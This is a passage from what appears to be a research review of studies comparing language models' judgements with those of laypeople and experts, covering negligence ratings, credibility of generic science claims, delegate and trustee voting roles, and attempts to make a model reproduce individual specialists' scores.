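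Ordinary people's judgements of negligence can differ from what textbooks teach. *The Generative Reasonable Person* (2025) repeats an earlier experiment on negligence with models in place of people. Courts and legal scholars hold that common practice should inform such judgements without deciding them, and economic theory emphasises the cost of a precaution. But the people in the original experiment cared much more about whether a precaution was common than about what it cost. On a 21-point scale, they judged skipping a common precaution 4.98 points more negligent than skipping a rare one. The precaution's cost made a difference of only 1.1 points, which could have been due to chance.

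Models also gave more weight to common practice than to cost, with average effects of 9.71 and 4.41 points. They had apparently learned how laypeople judge these cases, even though legal texts recommend something else. Cost had a larger effect on the models than on people in the original experiment, possibly because of those texts or because the experiment was too small to measure people's concern about cost accurately. The models were playing invented members of the public, which makes lay answers more likely, and no lawyers judged the same cases.

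In *Generics in science communication*, Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026) showed 18 research findings to 192 laypeople, 240 people with graduate or professional degrees, and two models, ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1. They worded each finding as a general claim, such as "Statins reduce the risk of major adverse cardiovascular events", in the past tense, or with a hedge such as "might". Respondents rated how credible each statement was and how widely it applied.

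Laypeople rated the general claims as more credible and more widely applicable than most scientists did, and the models rated them higher still. The models were not necessarily wrong. The findings came from leading journals, so high credibility ratings could be justified, and the study had no independent measure of how widely each finding applied. It also tested how respondents interpret a sentence rather than how they choose between an expert claim and a popular one.

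*From Delegates to Trustees* (Fulay, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence that one model can produce both public and expert answers. The researchers gave four models descriptions of 100 invented US voters. As a "delegate", a model predicted how each voter would vote on a policy. As a "trustee", it estimated how each outcome would affect the voter over time, and the researchers calculated a vote from those estimates.

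Support for limiting carbon emissions rose from 75% in the delegate role to nearly 100% in the trustee role when long-term effects had the most weight. The trustee votes were closer to expert consensus on this and other topics, such as vaccination and genetically modified food. The models could evidently predict a divided public as delegates and still vote for the position most experts hold as trustees.

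But the models may have been following their own default opinions, not the experts. On every policy with an expert consensus, each model's default answer agreed with that consensus. On policies without a consensus, the trustee votes also moved towards the model's default. Support for increasing immigration, for instance, rose from 59% to 92%. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to test topics where a model's default answer differs from the expert consensus.

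The economists' panel could supply such topics. Researchers could ask a model, in separate conversations, what most Americans think about a statement, what most economists think about it, and whether it is correct, with no mention of economists in the last question. Accurate answers to the first two questions would show that the model can match each view to the right group, and the third answer would show which view it gives by default. A third answer that matched the economists' view would not show that the model had weighed the evidence, because it could have learned to follow economists.

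Researchers would also have to decide which experts to use as the standard. Lin, Hirota and colleagues asked nine specialists in language technology and IT to explain how they scored business proposals, then tried to make an 8-billion-parameter model reproduce each person's scores. Without adjustment, the model exactly matched the specialist's scores between 2% and 34% of the time, depending on the specialist.

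They also edited the model's weights to make it score more like each specialist. Adding a specialist's stated criteria to their professional background made the match worse for seven of the nine. The specialists wrote down their criteria after scoring the proposals, so the criteria may not describe how they decided. Several of the scores, such as innovativeness, also had no correct answer. On questions like these, there may be no single expert view for a model to recover, and describing how an expert judges may not be enough to reproduce the judgement.
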